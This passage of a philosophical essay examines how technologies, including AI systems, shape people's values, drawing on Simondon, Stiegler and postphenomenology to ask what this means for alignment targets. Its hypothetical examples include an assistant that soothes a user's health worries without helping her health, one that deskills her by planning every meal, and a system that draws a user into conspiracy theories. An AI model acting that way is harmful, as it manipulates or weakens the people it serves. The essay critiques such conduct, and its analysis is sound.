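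Ammann's argument for self-determination suggests a different reply, that people can reach the same standard from several starting points. By Kant's test, someone who wants to be free to develop their own values should want the same for everyone. Someone choosing a society's rules without knowing their own place in it, as John Rawls imagined, would protect that freedom for whoever they turned out to be. John Stuart Mill argued that people should leave themselves room to change their minds because they have often been wrong about what is valuable. His argument also applies to the standard of legitimacy itself, which people should keep open to revision.

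A standard can pass its own test without being right. The leaders of Elsa's cult could hold that a change in values is legitimate when the cult approves of it, and the cult would approve of that rule. Agreement among Kant, Rawls and Mill is better support for a standard, though all three belong to the Western tradition whose concern with autonomy Aboodi considers parochial.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would look to agreement among the people affected. Such agreement gives the series of justifications a practical stopping point, as a vote does in politics, but it can't provide a final justification, because people also need values to decide who takes part and what makes an agreement fair.

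Ammann doesn't claim to have a final justification either. In reply to a commenter who noted that rulers and employers have long shaped what people value, Ammann agrees that nobody can completely escape their own time and place. On this view, the best people can do is look for processes that sometimes take them beyond their current beliefs. The alternatives face the same problem. Someone who takes present preferences as the target, for example, also has to explain why those preferences deserve that authority, and the explanation will appeal to values that people could come to reject.

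The regress matters less in extreme cases. Drugging Elsa is wrong by nearly any standard that people seriously defend, so developers can rule out such methods without settling which standard is correct. The regress matters much more in Alice's case. If people who talk to assistants every day come to see soothing as ordinary kindness, her assistant's behavior will be acceptable by their standard, and anyone who prefers the older standard will need a better reason than that it came first.

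## Simondon and Stiegler on how humans and technology form each other

The standards discussed so far all start with a person who already has values and is then affected by an AI system. The French philosopher Gilbert Simondon (1924–1989) thought it was a mistake to start from finished individuals. Bernard Stiegler (1952–2020), who built on Simondon's work, argued that humans have never existed without technology. Both held a version of co-constitution, the thesis that humans and technologies form each other. Neither wrote about alignment targets, so what their work implies for these targets is partly inference.

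### How individuals come about

In his main work, Simondon asks what makes something the individual it is. As Matt Bluemink explains in *Notes on Simondon's Individuation* (Epoché Magazine, 2026), Simondon found two traditional answers. Atomists hold that the real individuals are tiny particles and everything else is a chance combination of them. Followers of Aristotle hold that an individual arises when form combines with matter, as when a mould shapes clay into a brick. Simondon objects that both groups start from a principle that exists before the individual and is supposed to explain it, so they skip the process they should be explaining. He proposes to "know the individual through the individuation, rather than the individuation through the individual".

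Individuation is the process by which an individual takes shape. Simondon often illustrates it with the growth of crystals. Very pure water, for example, can stay liquid several degrees below freezing, but if a speck of ice falls in, crystals quickly spread through it. The cold water is metastable, which means it can stay unchanged for a long time but holds energy that lets a small disturbance start a new structure. Before the speck falls in, the water has the potential to form crystals but contains no crystals and no plan of them. The pre-individual is Simondon's term for reality in this state, with potentials that have not yet produced individuals.

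Unlike crystals, people keep taking shape for as long as they live. Simondon describes a living being as a "theater of individuation" and not only its result (quoted in Barthélémy 2015, *Life and Technology*). An accountant who has never cared about music may take up singing at fifty after her father dies. She had kept some potential that her settled life did not use, which is different from having been a singer all along.

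Simondon calls a relation between people transindividual when it draws on their remaining potential to become something else. In many of their other dealings, people meet as finished individuals with set roles, such as a cashier and a customer. In *On the mode of existence of technical objects*, Simondon (2017) uses invention as a model for the transindividual relation. Suppose a mechanic takes apart an old pump and works out why its inventor put a valve in an odd place. She has to think through the problem the inventor solved, and may develop new ways of thinking as a result. The pump connects her with the inventor, even though they never met. Someone who only uses the pump gets none of the inventor's thinking from it.

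Simondon may be unfair to Aristotle. *About time*, in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, points out that on Aristotle's view Socrates can come into existence as a definite individual and still change afterwards, for example by dyeing his hair. We could likewise say that Alice is a definite person whose values sometimes change. To disagree, Simondon's followers would have to show that her values, unlike her hair colour, are part of what makes her who she is. That is plausible for her deepest commitments but not for her taste in burgers.

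### Alienation from machines

Marx attributed factory workers' alienation mainly to other people owning the machines and taking the profits. Simondon accepts that this alienation exists, but thinks a deeper one comes from work itself. According to Maliński, Simondon dates it to the nineteenth century, when machines took over the handling of tools from people. Workers then served the machines but had no part in how they functioned. An owner or engineer who cares only about output is also cut off from the machine, so giving the factory to its workers would not be enough to end it.

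Simondon's remedy for alienation is for people to understand how machines work and help adapt and combine them. He compares this role to an orchestra conductor's, working among the musicians, rather than a slave-driver's. He also prefers "open" machines, which people can repair and alter, to closed ones. By this standard, someone who uses a chatbot every day without any idea of how it produces its replies is alienated from it, even if they like the replies.

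This remedy gives too little weight to ownership. A company may have commercial reasons to hide how its product works, and technical education won't give users access to a model that the company keeps secret.

### From new needs to unfinished values

Simondon comes closest to the question of alignment targets when he writes about needs. *Culture and technics* (Simondon, 2015; first published in 1965) compares two ways in which people change one another. Upbringing acts on people directly, as a gardener grafts and prunes a rose, while technology acts on them through their surroundings, as a farmer prepares the soil. In a traditional village, a pump just supplies water, which people wanted anyway. But industrial technology changes people's surroundings so much that they have to adapt, and they acquire new needs as they adapt.

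One of Simondon's examples is the Eiffel Tower. Gustave Eiffel built it as a feat of construction for an exhibition. It later became a beacon for aircraft and then a support for radio and television antennas, and by that time, Simondon remarks, people would have had to build it if it hadn't existed. In his view, an achievement of this kind gets its justification from the needs it creates, not from needs that existed beforehand. He therefore objects to limiting technology by a culture's present norms, because this treats the status quo as if it could already supply "a final code of values".

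That is a claim about whole cultures. To apply it to an alignment target for one person takes an argument that Simondon does not give:

1. Alice goes on taking shape for as long as she lives. Simondon says this of all living beings.
2. Her values take shape along with her, and technology has a part in this. This goes a little beyond Simondon's remarks about needs and norms.
3. A record of her values therefore describes one stage of an unfinished process. This is an inference.
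4. Such a record cannot be the starting point for judging the process. This is a further inference.

The fourth step is doubtful. Simondon objects to *explaining* individuals by something that exists before them, but a developer who takes Alice's preferences as a target is not trying to explain her. Values can result from a process and still be a good standard for judging it, just as a judge educated in state schools can rule against the state. The argument shows that Alice's present values are partial and open to revision, but it doesn't show that her assistant should ignore them.

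*On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects* supports this more modest conclusion. Simondon complains that people treat a machine as a closed block, complete in its present state. He compares this to reducing a person to a fixed set of virtues and vices, which most people would recognise as crude. An assistant does something similar if it stores a list of Alice's preferences and treats them as permanent.

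A developer who followed Simondon would pay less attention to whether Alice got what she preferred and more to whether her relation with the assistant left her able to develop. The assistant would treat its profile of her as provisional, show her how it chose her meals, and let her change the method. It might also put her in touch with people working on the same problem so they could learn from one another's solutions. Education would matter as much as design. Simondon wanted children to start learning about technology earlier, alongside their culture, so that the norms they absorb in childhood do not stay cut off from the machines they later live with.

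However, many bad products also create the needs that justify them. Once Alice depends on an assistant that soothes her, she too might say that someone would have to invent it if it didn't exist. Simondon partly answers this by distinguishing great technical achievements from everyday goods such as cars and household appliances, which he thinks commerce has overloaded with prestige and fantasy. A companion app designed to sell subscriptions seems closer to the car than to the tower. But to draw this line, a developer needs to know which new needs are worth creating, and Simondon offers little help with that. He calls a major technical act a wager and accepts that it is dangerous, but the people who would suffer if it failed may reasonably want their present values to count.

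### No humans before tools

Stiegler's first book retells the Greek myth of Epimetheus, who hands out abilities such as speed, claws and fur to the animals and has none left for humans. His brother Prometheus makes up for this by stealing fire and technical skill from the gods. Stiegler takes the myth to show that humans have no essence of their own for their tools to serve. He criticises Simondon for leaving room for a stage of human life before technology.

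Ross (2021), in *Psychopolitical Anaphylaxis*, describes Stiegler's account of how the human brain and hand evolved together with the tool, so that it makes no sense to ask which came first. In Stiegler's view, humans became animals that cannot survive without "organs" outside their bodies, from chipped stones to computers.

Memory is Stiegler's main example of how these outside organs affect the mind. He starts from the philosopher Edmund Husserl's account of listening to a melody. Listeners must retain the note that has just passed, or they would hear only separate sounds. Husserl calls this primary retention, and calls remembering the tune the next day secondary retention. Stiegler adds tertiary retention, which is memory stored in artefacts such as books, recordings and databases.

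Recordings preserve what people might forget, but they also change how people listen. Before the phonograph, nobody could hear exactly the same performance twice. Now people can, and they notice different things the second time because they remember the first. Writing may have had larger effects. *Aux miroirs de l'intelligence artificielle* (La Grande Conversation, 2026), an interview with the philosopher Anne Alombert, includes the remark that alphabetic writing was spreading when philosophy began. Being able to reread an argument would make it easier to criticise, though the timing doesn't prove that writing made philosophy possible.

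Stiegler extends the account to what people want. According to Moore's *Crediting Stiegler*, Stiegler thinks that biological drives exist without technology but desires do not. Desires form when tools, and the norms for using them, lead people to put off immediate satisfaction and work towards something. Hunger is a drive, while wanting to become a good cook is a desire that depends on knives, recipes and a custom of sharing meals. Moore notes that the claim that desires depend on technology is now among Stiegler's most heavily criticised. If it is right, no version of Alice has desires that owe nothing to technology, though developers could still compare her desires with and without a particular assistant.

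### Remedy and poison

Stiegler calls every technology a *pharmakon*, a Greek word that means both remedy and poison. He takes the idea from his mentor Jacques Derrida, who found it in Plato. In one of Plato's dialogues, a king rejects the gift of writing because he thinks people who rely on it will stop exercising their memories. Writing does let people forget, but it also lets them build on thoughts that no one could keep in mind unaided. Stiegler doesn't think people can have the benefit without the harm, since both come from storing memory outside the body.

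Stiegler calls the poisonous side proletarianisation. For Marx, the proletariat were workers who did not own the means of production. Stiegler uses the term for the loss of knowledge to machines, which can happen to anyone. People hand over their knowledge and decisions to a technology and cannot take the knowledge back. In his account, people lost practical skill in the nineteenth century, knowledge of how to live in the twentieth, and theoretical knowledge in the twenty-first.

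One of Moore's examples is the Amazon warehouse, where beepers keep workers collecting items on a very demanding schedule. Suppose an experienced worker in an older warehouse knew where everything was, which aisles were crowded in the morning and which boxes crushed easily. The company installs a system that records the locations, works out the routes and tells her through a headset where to go next. Her knowledge, or something that does the same job, is now in the system, but she can't examine its rules or try out improvements. The company may collect more items per hour, and she may find the job less tiring, but she has stopped learning from it, and the worker who replaces her never acquires the knowledge she had.

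Moore contrasts such cases with that of a pianist. Years of practice change the pianist's hands and hearing, but the pianist also masters the instrument and can do new things with it. Stiegler is therefore objecting to technologies that change people without letting them learn from the technology or change it in return, rather than to technological influence in general.

An assistant could have this effect while satisfying Alice completely. Suppose it plans her meals for two years, orders the ingredients and tells her each step. The meals are good and she rates them highly, but by the end she can't cook without it or say why a menu suits her. Judged by her preferences, the assistant has succeeded, but Stiegler would say she has lost something. She could fairly answer that she never wanted to learn to cook, and that nobody can know how to do everything. Most people live well enough without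 knowing how to mill flour or repair a gearbox. Stiegler's case is much stronger for the knowledge people need to judge and revise what they want. If Alice can no longer tell a good menu from a bad one, her ratings don't show that the assistant is serving her well.

### Care in place of preference

Stiegler's alternative to satisfying preferences is care. The titles of his last books play on the French verbs *penser* (to think) and *panser* (to dress a wound), which sound alike. In the *Digital knowledge* interview, Stiegler calls for an economy of "de-proletarianization", which he also calls an economy of care. In this economy, people would use technologies to regain knowledge and produce it together, instead of only consuming what the technologies offer.

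Ross traces part of this idea to the biologist Alfred Lotka, who wrote just after the Second World War. Lotka thought that people had perfected their instruments and machines, while the "adjustors", the knowledge and wisdom to use such power well, lagged behind. For an AI developer, this would mean that a more capable system needs users and institutions that have learned to live with it. An assistant built on this idea might ask Alice to plan two dinners a week herself and then discuss them with her. It would aim to leave her knowing more about food, even if she gave it lower ratings at first.

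Stiegler tried out his ideas in Plaine Commune, a district just north of Paris, where residents, businesses and community groups worked with academics on local problems. According to Moore, its most visible project is a clinic run by the child psychiatrist Marie-Claude Bossière, which deals with the effects of too much screen time on young children. Those involved realised that exhausted parents were using tablets and television as childcare, and one of the clinic's more notable achievements was a local babysitting network. A developer who looked only at the children's preferences or the tablet's design could easily have missed the parents' need for childcare. But a babysitting network is a small result for such an ambitious theory, and in low moments Stiegler privately called his local experiments a failure. The reasons given were poor funding, politicians who needed quick results and a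 shortage of suitable projects. Barthélémy's criticism of Stiegler suggests he also never worked out clearly enough what the experiments were for.

### Recent work on AI

Alombert, who teaches at Paris 8 University and wrote with Stiegler, has done much to apply his ideas to AI. In *L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?* (2025), she objects to the term "artificial intelligence" because it attributes mental abilities to devices. She asks instead how the digital industries are changing people's minds and societies, and whether people could produce AI collectively to escape the control of private companies that operate it opaquely. In July 2025 she published *Pharmacologie de l' « intelligence artificielle »*, whose title applies the idea of the *pharmakon* to AI.

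Collective production would not stop AI from shaping what people want. A recommender owned by its users could still narrow their tastes, but the users could inspect it and change its rules, which the warehouse worker could not do. How much this helps depends on how many users take part. If a few enthusiasts make all the decisions, everyone else is in much the same position as a company's customers.

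Alombert also worries about stored memory that people can't trust. In a passage that Moore quotes, she argues that if generated images and texts become common enough, people may stop believing any image or text. This harm would differ from persuading people of something false. People who no longer trust any record would find it harder to learn from others, and so harder to notice that their own values had gone wrong.

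In *The machines never stop*, Ferrara (2025) examines why people willingly give up knowledge. He begins with E. M. Forster's short story "The Machine Stops", in which people have let a machine run their lives. Ferrara reads the story as Plato's cave in reverse, with people choosing to sink back into automatic thinking, and connects Stiegler's philosophy with recent psychological studies of how people approach AI. This willing loss of knowledge is hard for a preference-based alignment target to handle, because each person may prefer the easier option every time.

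Writers who draw on Simondon tend to be less alarmed. *AI after Simondon* (Iapaolo, Aires and Rella, 2026) reports on eleven presentations at a June 2025 conference in Milan. Matt Ratto and Sarah Gram argued that humans and machines individuate together, so generative AI redistributes agency between them rather than simply confronting people from outside. Luuk Stellinga criticised "human-centred AI" for treating systems as tools that humans steer, when the systems already embody values. Tyler Reigeluth proposed that people think in terms of maintaining AI, not mastering it. Susana Aires suggested that teachers ask how students can understand AI's operations instead of whether AI belongs in the classroom, which is close to what Simondon wanted from education.

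Stellinga's criticism bears most directly on alignment. A developer who promises to put "the human" at the centre still has to say which human, because a person who has used AI for ten years may want different things from one who has not. The report also includes a warning that Simondon developed his ideas in response to particular machines and disputes of the mid-twentieth century. One speaker, who followed a single purple pixel through an image model, asked whether Simondon's vocabulary fits what such models do. These accounts are interpretations of AI, and none measures how far people's values have changed.

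### Can anyone test this?

The thesis that humans and technologies form each other is hard to falsify. If people's values change after a new technology arrives, a defender can attribute the change to the technology, and if their values stay the same, a defender can say that older technologies had already formed those values. Stigler and Becker made a similar complaint about economists who explain behaviour by appealing to changes in taste.

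Defenders can reply that the thesis isn't meant to be a scientific hypothesis. Barthélémy describes Simondon's project as a philosophical attempt to unify the sciences, and calls it "non-scientific" for that reason. He admits that some of the biology Simondon relied on is out of date, but thinks many of Simondon's intuitions can survive without it. This is a fair defence of the philosophy, but a developer can't use the philosophy alone to show that a particular chatbot is changing its users. That requires testing narrower claims that could turn out to be false, such as the claim that people who let an assistant plan their meals get worse at planning them.

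Stiegler's later work has a different problem. Moore, who worked with him, writes that his early books argued patiently, but that his later ones often lack careful readings of other philosophers and enough evidence for their catastrophic diagnoses. David-François Sebbah, another contributor to the collection that Moore introduces, hears an "almost oracular tone" in them, although Stiegler himself attacked computational capitalism for its blind certainty. In the same collection, Barthélémy complains that Stiegler kept inventing terms without developing them into concepts, and referred readers to future books that never appeared.

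Moore partly defends Stiegler with an idea Stiegler often cited, the anthropologist Gregory Bateson's account of alcoholics who can't give up drinking because it has become part of who they are. Moore suggests that exhausted people cling to their certainties in a similar way, and that Stiegler may have been exhausted too. This might explain Stiegler's tone, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence. A better defence is that readers can accept his account of memory, or his distinction between the pianist and the warehouse worker, without believing that civilisation is collapsing.

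### What counts as care

A more serious objection for alignment is that "care" already contains a view about how people should live. Stiegler might think an assistant that makes Alice plan her own dinners is caring, while Alice might find it bossy. Stiegler valued truth to the extent that it is therapeutic, but calling something therapeutic requires some idea of health.

Stiegler's hopes for participation face the same difficulty. He praised amateurs who learn to use technology to investigate the world for themselves. Moore asks how to distinguish Bellingcat, a group of investigative citizen journalists, from the Flat Earth Society, whose members also gather proofs and hold conferences. Bob, the user whom a system converted to conspiracy theories, might spend his evenings studying video footage and debating it with friends. He would be active, skilled and part of a community that shares its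 knowledge. Stiegler did expect amateurs to consult experts, which would rule out some of what Bob does, but Moore concedes that there are no easy answers.

Stiegler's defenders can draw on Georges Canguilhem, a philosopher of medicine whom Stiegler cited. Canguilhem defined health by people's ability to cope with changes in their surroundings and adopt new norms of life, not by a list of normal traits. Illness, he thought, narrows the range of changes they can tolerate. Care would mean protecting this ability without prescribing which norms people adopt. Bob would be in poor health if he could no longer take in anything that contradicted his theories, whatever those theories were.

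This requires people to accept much less than a full account of the good life would, and it gives a developer something to look for. But it is still a value, and not everyone shares it. Members of a religious order, for example, may have vowed to keep one rule for life, and may regard the wish for new norms as a temptation. If they asked an AI system to help them keep the rule, a developer who followed Canguilhem would have to decide whether helping them was a form of care.

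## Postphenomenology and values that change with technology

Simondon and Stiegler wrote about humans and technology in general, which makes their claims hard to test. Postphenomenologists study particular technologies in use, such as ultrasound scanners or smart glasses, and ask how each one affects what people perceive, do and care about. The American philosopher Don Ihde founded this approach, which combines phenomenology (the study of how things appear in experience) with pragmatism. Its followers regard earlier philosophers of technology, such as Jacques Ellul, as too abstract and pessimistic.

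### Four ways of relating to a technology

Ihde's main claim is that a technology in use is part of the relation between a person and the world, and not just one more object in the world. An astronomer sees the moon through a telescope, and the telescope affects what there is to see. Pavanini (2024), in *Postphenomenology and Human Constitutive Technicity*, sets out the four relations that Ihde distinguished in 1990:

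| Relation | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Embodiment | People perceive the world through the technology and stop noticing it | A telescope |
| Hermeneutic | People read the technology for information about the world | A thermometer |
| Alterity | People deal with the technology much as they would with another person | A doll |
| Background | The technology changes people's surroundings without their noticing it | A ventilation system |

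Ihde doesn't think a technology determines how people relate to it. A pencil can be a writing tool or a bookmark, and he calls this openness to different uses "multistability".

A recommender is mostly in the background. When Finley, who became obsessed with jazz, opens the app, the system has already ranked the videos, and Finley sees the videos but not the ranking. The relation becomes hermeneutic if Finley reads the list as information about Finley's own taste ("I must really like jazz"). Finley could question that conclusion, but has no occasion to question a ranking that stays in the background.

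A chatbot is harder to place among Ihde's human-technology relations because it can fit several of them. Yun, Taranova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras*, had people talk for a month with a human-like chatbot called Day and then showed them how it worked. Half of the 22 participants felt that Day had its own agenda. When they saw its programmed goals, all of them reinterpreted their conversations, but they went on using phrases such as "Day wanted depth". Day moved between an alterity relation, in which it seemed like someone, and an embodiment relation, in which it was a medium that people hardly noticed. A chatbot can also be hermeneutic, as when someone asks how much salt a burger contains and reads off the number. Telling users that they are talking to a machine is therefore unlikely to settle how they relate to it.

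### How technologies enter moral decisions

Ihde observes that people have always lived with technologies. The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek goes further, holding that what counts as "human" and "world" takes shape only through them. He also applies this idea to morality, writing that technologies play "an active, though not a final, role in morality" (quoted in Danaher and Sætra, *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, 2023).

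His study of ultrasound, which Kudina (2023) discusses in *Moral Hermeneutics and Technology*, illustrates this role. A scan shows the fetus on a screen, and how it appears there affects how parents think about its future and what they feel responsible for. Because a scan can reveal a serious condition before birth, parents may have to decide what to do about one, and even declining the scan becomes a choice they may have to defend. The scanner thus helps determine which moral decisions parents have to make.

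Kudina argues that technologies also affect the values people use to make such decisions. If so, a developer can't assume that users will judge a system by the standards they had before using it. In another of Yun and colleagues' studies, 20 participants compared a portrait of their values based on their survey answers with one an AI had inferred from their conversations. Five preferred the AI's version. One realised she had misread some of the survey questions, and another attributed her conservative answers to a Korean habit of choosing the middle option. But some found the AI's reasoning so persuasive that they immediately revised their view of themselves, and several noticed they were deferring to the machine.

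These are changes in how people describe their values, which may or may not change the values themselves. They still matter for alignment, because a company that asks users to confirm an AI-written summary of their values could end up with a target that the AI has partly written.

### Google Glass and the meaning of privacy

Google introduced Glass in 2013 as internet-connected goggles with a camera, which could overlay digital information on what the wearer saw. The company paid a lot of attention to wearers' privacy, which it understood as control over their own data. This did little for the people around them, who couldn't tell whether a wearer was filming on a date, in a cinema or in a gym locker room.

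Kudina and Verbeek (2019), in *Ethics from Within*, examined online discussions of Google Glass to see how people gave new meanings to privacy. They call this approach studying "morality in the making". The discussions are useful partly because people described their worries in their own words. A survey that defined privacy in advance as control over data would have missed worries about privacy in any other sense.

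As van de Poel and Kudina (2022) report in *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change*, people described Glass as "the end of privacy as we know it", but they hadn't stopped caring about privacy. They connected it with several things that control over data doesn't fully cover:

- civil inattention, the courtesy by which strangers in public leave one another alone
- people's freedom to form their own identity
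- the sharing of experiences online
- the difference between moments that people remember and moments that they can expect everyone to forget.

The study is good evidence that Google's definition of privacy was too narrow for what people cared about, but weaker evidence that their values changed. Diners may always have wanted strangers not to film them but had no reason to say so before. Online comments also can't show how common a view is or whether it lasts. Developers could still learn from the study, because a company that had consulted only wearers would have missed most of the problem.

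### Values as tools for solving problems

Van de Poel and Kudina explain such cases with the philosophy of John Dewey. They treat values as "evaluative devices", which people carry over from earlier experience and at least partly share with others. Like other tools, a value that has worked well can fail in a new kind of situation. Technology changes values mainly by creating these situations:

1. A new technology leaves people uneasy, though they may not yet be able to say what the problem is. Dewey calls this an indeterminate situation.
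2. Their immediate reaction conflicts with the general values they already hold.
3. They try out different ways of understanding the situation and their values, and act on one of them.
4. If this settles the situation, they may use the same understanding again, and other people may adopt it.

Van de Poel and Kudina illustrate three kinds of value change with the example of Jane, who is very hungry and has four slices of bread to share with her brother. Her first impulse is to eat them all, but she also believes in sharing. She decides to take three, because she is hungrier than he is and would be satisfied with one slice in his place. If this new understanding of fairness applies only to their lunch, the change is "value dynamism". If many people reach similar conclusions in other situations, and justice comes to mean giving according to need, the change is "value adaptation". In a society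 with no idea of sharing, repeated quarrels over food might produce one, and that change would be "value emergence".

Van de Poel and Kudina's real cases are less clear-cut. The internet's early users valued keeping everything, until people began to lose jobs over old photographs. In 2014 Europe recognised a "right to be forgotten", which van de Poel and Kudina classify as value adaptation, although they acknowledge that a 1974 British law already allowed people to leave some criminal convictions behind. Their example of value emergence is sustainability. The word goes back to German forestry in 1713, but sustainability became a widely shared value only after a United Nations commission's 1987 report. In a summary of the article, van de Poel (2022) gives explainability as an example for AI, saying that people began to treat it as a value because machine-learning systems were so opaque. He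 also says that the new ideas about Glass did not affect the general understanding of privacy. By his account, the Glass study found value dynamism but no lasting change in a shared value.

The pragmatist account gives a reason to welcome some changes in values, since people may need new values to deal with new problems. A designer working from a fixed list of values in 1950 would probably have left out sustainability. The account also suggests a different objection to the assistant that soothed Alice's worries about her health. By soothing her, the assistant removed an unease that could have led her to ask whether her diet still suited her and what she wanted from it. Even if Alice felt that the situation was settled, soothing her did nothing for her health, and van de Poel and Kudina hold that whether a solution works depends largely on the external world.

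This test is less helpful when nobody disputes the external facts. Suppose Alice is healthy and has to choose between a demanding career and more time with friends. Either choice could settle her unease. Van de Poel and Kudina say people judge the outcome partly by their values, which may change during the inquiry, so the test can't show that one choice was better unless people also agree on which values to use.

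### Six mechanisms of moral change

Danaher and Sætra offer a more detailed list of the ways in which technology can change morality. They mean social morality, which is what people believe to be good or right and how they act on those beliefs. They take no position on whether moral truth itself can change. Their six mechanisms often work together:

- Technology can change people's options. Once ventilators could keep a body alive after the brain had stopped working, doctors had to ask whether to do so in order to preserve organs for donation. Algorithms that support decisions can also narrow the options, for example by highlighting those most likely to be good for someone.
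- Technology can change the cost of a choice. By the estimates that Danaher and Sætra cite, contraception cut the yearly risk of unwanted pregnancy from over 85% to under 5%, and sex outside marriage became much more acceptable. Deepfakes and algorithmically curated feeds, on the other hand, make the truth harder to find.
- Technology can make new relationships possible. If people come to have AI systems or robots as partners, they will have to decide whether these relationships are as valuable as human ones, and whether it is wrong to mistreat a robot.
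- Technology can change what people expect within a relationship. Smartphones have led many workplaces to expect prompt replies to email. For software engineers who use AI, Yun and colleagues propose reviews that cover their prompts as well as their code, which would create a new obligation between colleagues.
- Technology can change the balance of power in a relationship. The warehouse system that replaced an experienced worker's knowledge, for example, also shifted power from her to the company.
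- Technology can change how people perceive a situation, by giving them new information, mental models or metaphors. The AI portraits had this effect on some of Yun and colleagues' participants, who came to see their own values differently.

The list helps a developer look for possible effects, but not predict which way they will go. When truth becomes harder to find, people may settle for reassurance or a sense of belonging, or they may value truth more because it is scarce. Labour-saving household machines may have made it easier for women to take paid work, and so created an expectation that they would. But some scholars argue that washing machines just raised standards of cleanliness and kept women washing.

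*Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, a reply to Danaher and Sætra, adds that moral concepts affect the outcome. Ventilators could keep a body alive, but the concept of "brain death" helped people decide what this meant for treating patients. Similarly, people who describe the end of a relationship with an AI companion as a bereavement may expect more from the company that shuts the product down than people who describe it as a cancelled subscription.

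When technology makes a behaviour less risky, people may also act differently without any change in their values. Stigler and Becker could say that contraception made sex outside marriage less risky without changing people's tastes. Danaher and Sætra describe a change in moral belief, because many people no longer think such sex is shameful. Both may be right, since people may first change their behaviour because it has become safer and later stop believing it was wrong. If the risk returned and people became more careful but still saw nothing shameful in sex outside marriage, this would show that their moral beliefs had changed as well as the risk.

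### Designing for values that will change

If values change along with technology, developers can't build a system to match a final list of values. They need to anticipate changes and keep revising the system after release. Van de Poel suggests making AI systems adjustable so they can accommodate new values. Energy systems lacked this flexibility. Engineers designed them before sustainability was a major value, and societies now have to replace much of what they built.

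David Collingridge described in 1980 why anticipation is difficult. When a technology is new, developers can still change it but don't know what its effects will be. By the time they know, the technology is so much a part of society that it is hard to change. Kudina adds that the values people use to judge the effects may also have changed by then. Verbeek (2013), in *Technology design as experimental ethics*, likewise remarks that the ethics of technology has become complicated now that philosophers have blurred the boundary between people and artefacts.

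Kudina and Verbeek respond by proposing a modest kind of anticipation, in which researchers study how people discuss a technology while its meaning is still unsettled. The maker of a companion chatbot could give it to a few hundred people, study how they and their families talk about friendship and loyalty over a year, and then decide what to change before a wider release. It would be important to include the families because, like people near someone wearing Glass, they may notice problems that users don't. Danaher and Sætra hypothesize that technologies tend to reduce the immediate downsides of a choice while increasing its long-term downsides. If that is true of companion chatbots, a study that ended after a month would make them look better than they are.

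Developers who keep a system adjustable still have to decide which changes in users' values it should follow. If Alice's assistant has made her care less about her health, updating its target to match could make the problem worse. *The message hidden within the pattern*, an article on what its author calls the "reverse alignment problem", argues that alignment works in both directions, so people's values can also come to fit their machines.

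In *Aligning artificial intelligence with human values*, Han, Kelly and colleagues (2022) apply the idea of technological mediation to alignment and combine it with a theory of "material values" associated with the phenomenologist Max Scheler. In an earlier conference paper, *Reflections on Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Han, Kelly and colleagues (2020) reviewed work on AI from leading information-systems and AI journals and proposed using the two theories to build a common principle of human values.

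The two theories make an unusual pair because Scheler thought that values themselves don't change, although people can become better or worse at feeling them. A developer who accepted both theories could say that Alice's assistant had dulled her sense of the value of health without making health any less valuable. This gives the developer a standard that the assistant can't change. But that standard is only useful to someone who believes in unchanging values and can tell which of Alice's feelings reveal them. People from different cultures may disagree on both points.

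### Is there something purely human underneath?

Pavanini argues that postphenomenologists contradict themselves. They say that humans and technologies constitute each other, but some of their analyses assume a human nature that existed before technology. His main example is Verbeek's idea of "cyborg relations". In an embodiment relation, such as looking through a telescope, we can still tell the person and the technology apart. Verbeek thinks we can no longer do this with pacemakers, antidepressants or brain implants, because they physically alter the person. He writes that intentionality, the way experience is directed at the world, used to be "exclusively human" but now also belongs to technology and to mixtures of humans and technology.

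Pavanini replies that if technology has always helped to form people's relation to the world, it can't have begun to do so with antidepressants. He also sees no clear historical break, since a herbal infusion can alter body and mind too, and dentures and tattoos were part of people's bodies long before electronic implants. He finds a similar assumption in one of Ihde's thought experiments, in which humans without technology live in a sheltered garden and eat fish and nuts. Pavanini asks how they caught the fish and cracked the nuts. The oldest known stone tools are about 3.3 million years old, while the human genus appeared about 2.8 million years ago, so he concludes that technology is older than humans. He recommends that postphenomenologists adopt the view, which he finds in Stiegler and the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, that technology made humans what they are during evolution.

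Postphenomenologists could answer that they study how a particular device changes someone's experience now, which doesn't require settling how the human hand or brain evolved. Pavanini says that the two approaches differ more in focus than in what they claim exists, and he points to recent work by Ihde and the archaeologist Lambros Malafouris that brings them together. The postphenomenologists' reply is convincing for devices such as Glass, but it doesn't justify Verbeek's phrase "exclusively human". Verbeek would do better to say that new implants change people who were already partly formed by older technologies.

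### Where do the norms come from?

The other criticism concerns how postphenomenologists can judge the changes they describe. Heidegger's "essence of modern technology" is the idea that modern technology in general leads people to see everything, including one another, as a resource. Ihde and Verbeek rejected this idea in order to study concrete technologies. *Beyond the means?* (2025), an article from Radboud University, argues that this rejection undermines their own normative aims, and that their account of mediation continues the view they meant to replace, which treats technology as a mere instrument.

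The lack of a general standard could be a problem. Suppose a postphenomenologist finds that companion chatbots have changed what users mean by friendship, so that they now expect a good friend to be always available and never disagree. This finding describes the change but doesn't establish whether it is bad. If the researcher's own idea of friendship also came partly from letters and telephones, it isn't obvious why that idea should have more authority. Heidegger could at least have objected that the users were treating friendship as a resource.

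One reply comes from Van de Poel and Kudina's pragmatism, which holds that values can justify a judgment without an unchanging foundation. They do so by connecting it with people's earlier judgments and with the judgments of others, much as a court can justify a ruling by its fit with other cases. For example, a critic of companion chatbots could point out that people who admire friends for never disagreeing also say they want friends who tell them when they are making a mistake. This objection needs no theory of technology's essence, and users can recognise it as their own.

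This kind of criticism worked well in the case of Glass because most of its critics had never worn it. They had formed their ideas of privacy in restaurants, changing rooms and cinemas, so they could judge Glass by a standard it had not shaped. If the same few chatbots had influenced nearly everyone's views about friendship, a critic would have to look for evidence outside those views, such as whether people still had anyone to turn to when they were ill.

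## How much AI systems change what people believe, want and value

If AI systems hardly change people's preferences, developers can reasonably treat those preferences as fixed, record what people want and build a system to match. If the changes are large and lasting, the record goes out of date partly because of the system built from it.

Researchers studying AI influence have measured several different things. An assistant might change Alice's beliefs, for example by leading her to think that a burger contains less salt than it does. It might change an attitude, which is her evaluation of one particular thing, such as a proposed tax on sugary drinks. It might change her preferences, so that she starts asking it for advice instead of asking her sister. Or it might lead her to value her health less, which would affect many decisions besides what she eats. Only the last is clearly a change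 in her ends, but a changed preference is enough to cause problems for an alignment target defined in terms of preferences.

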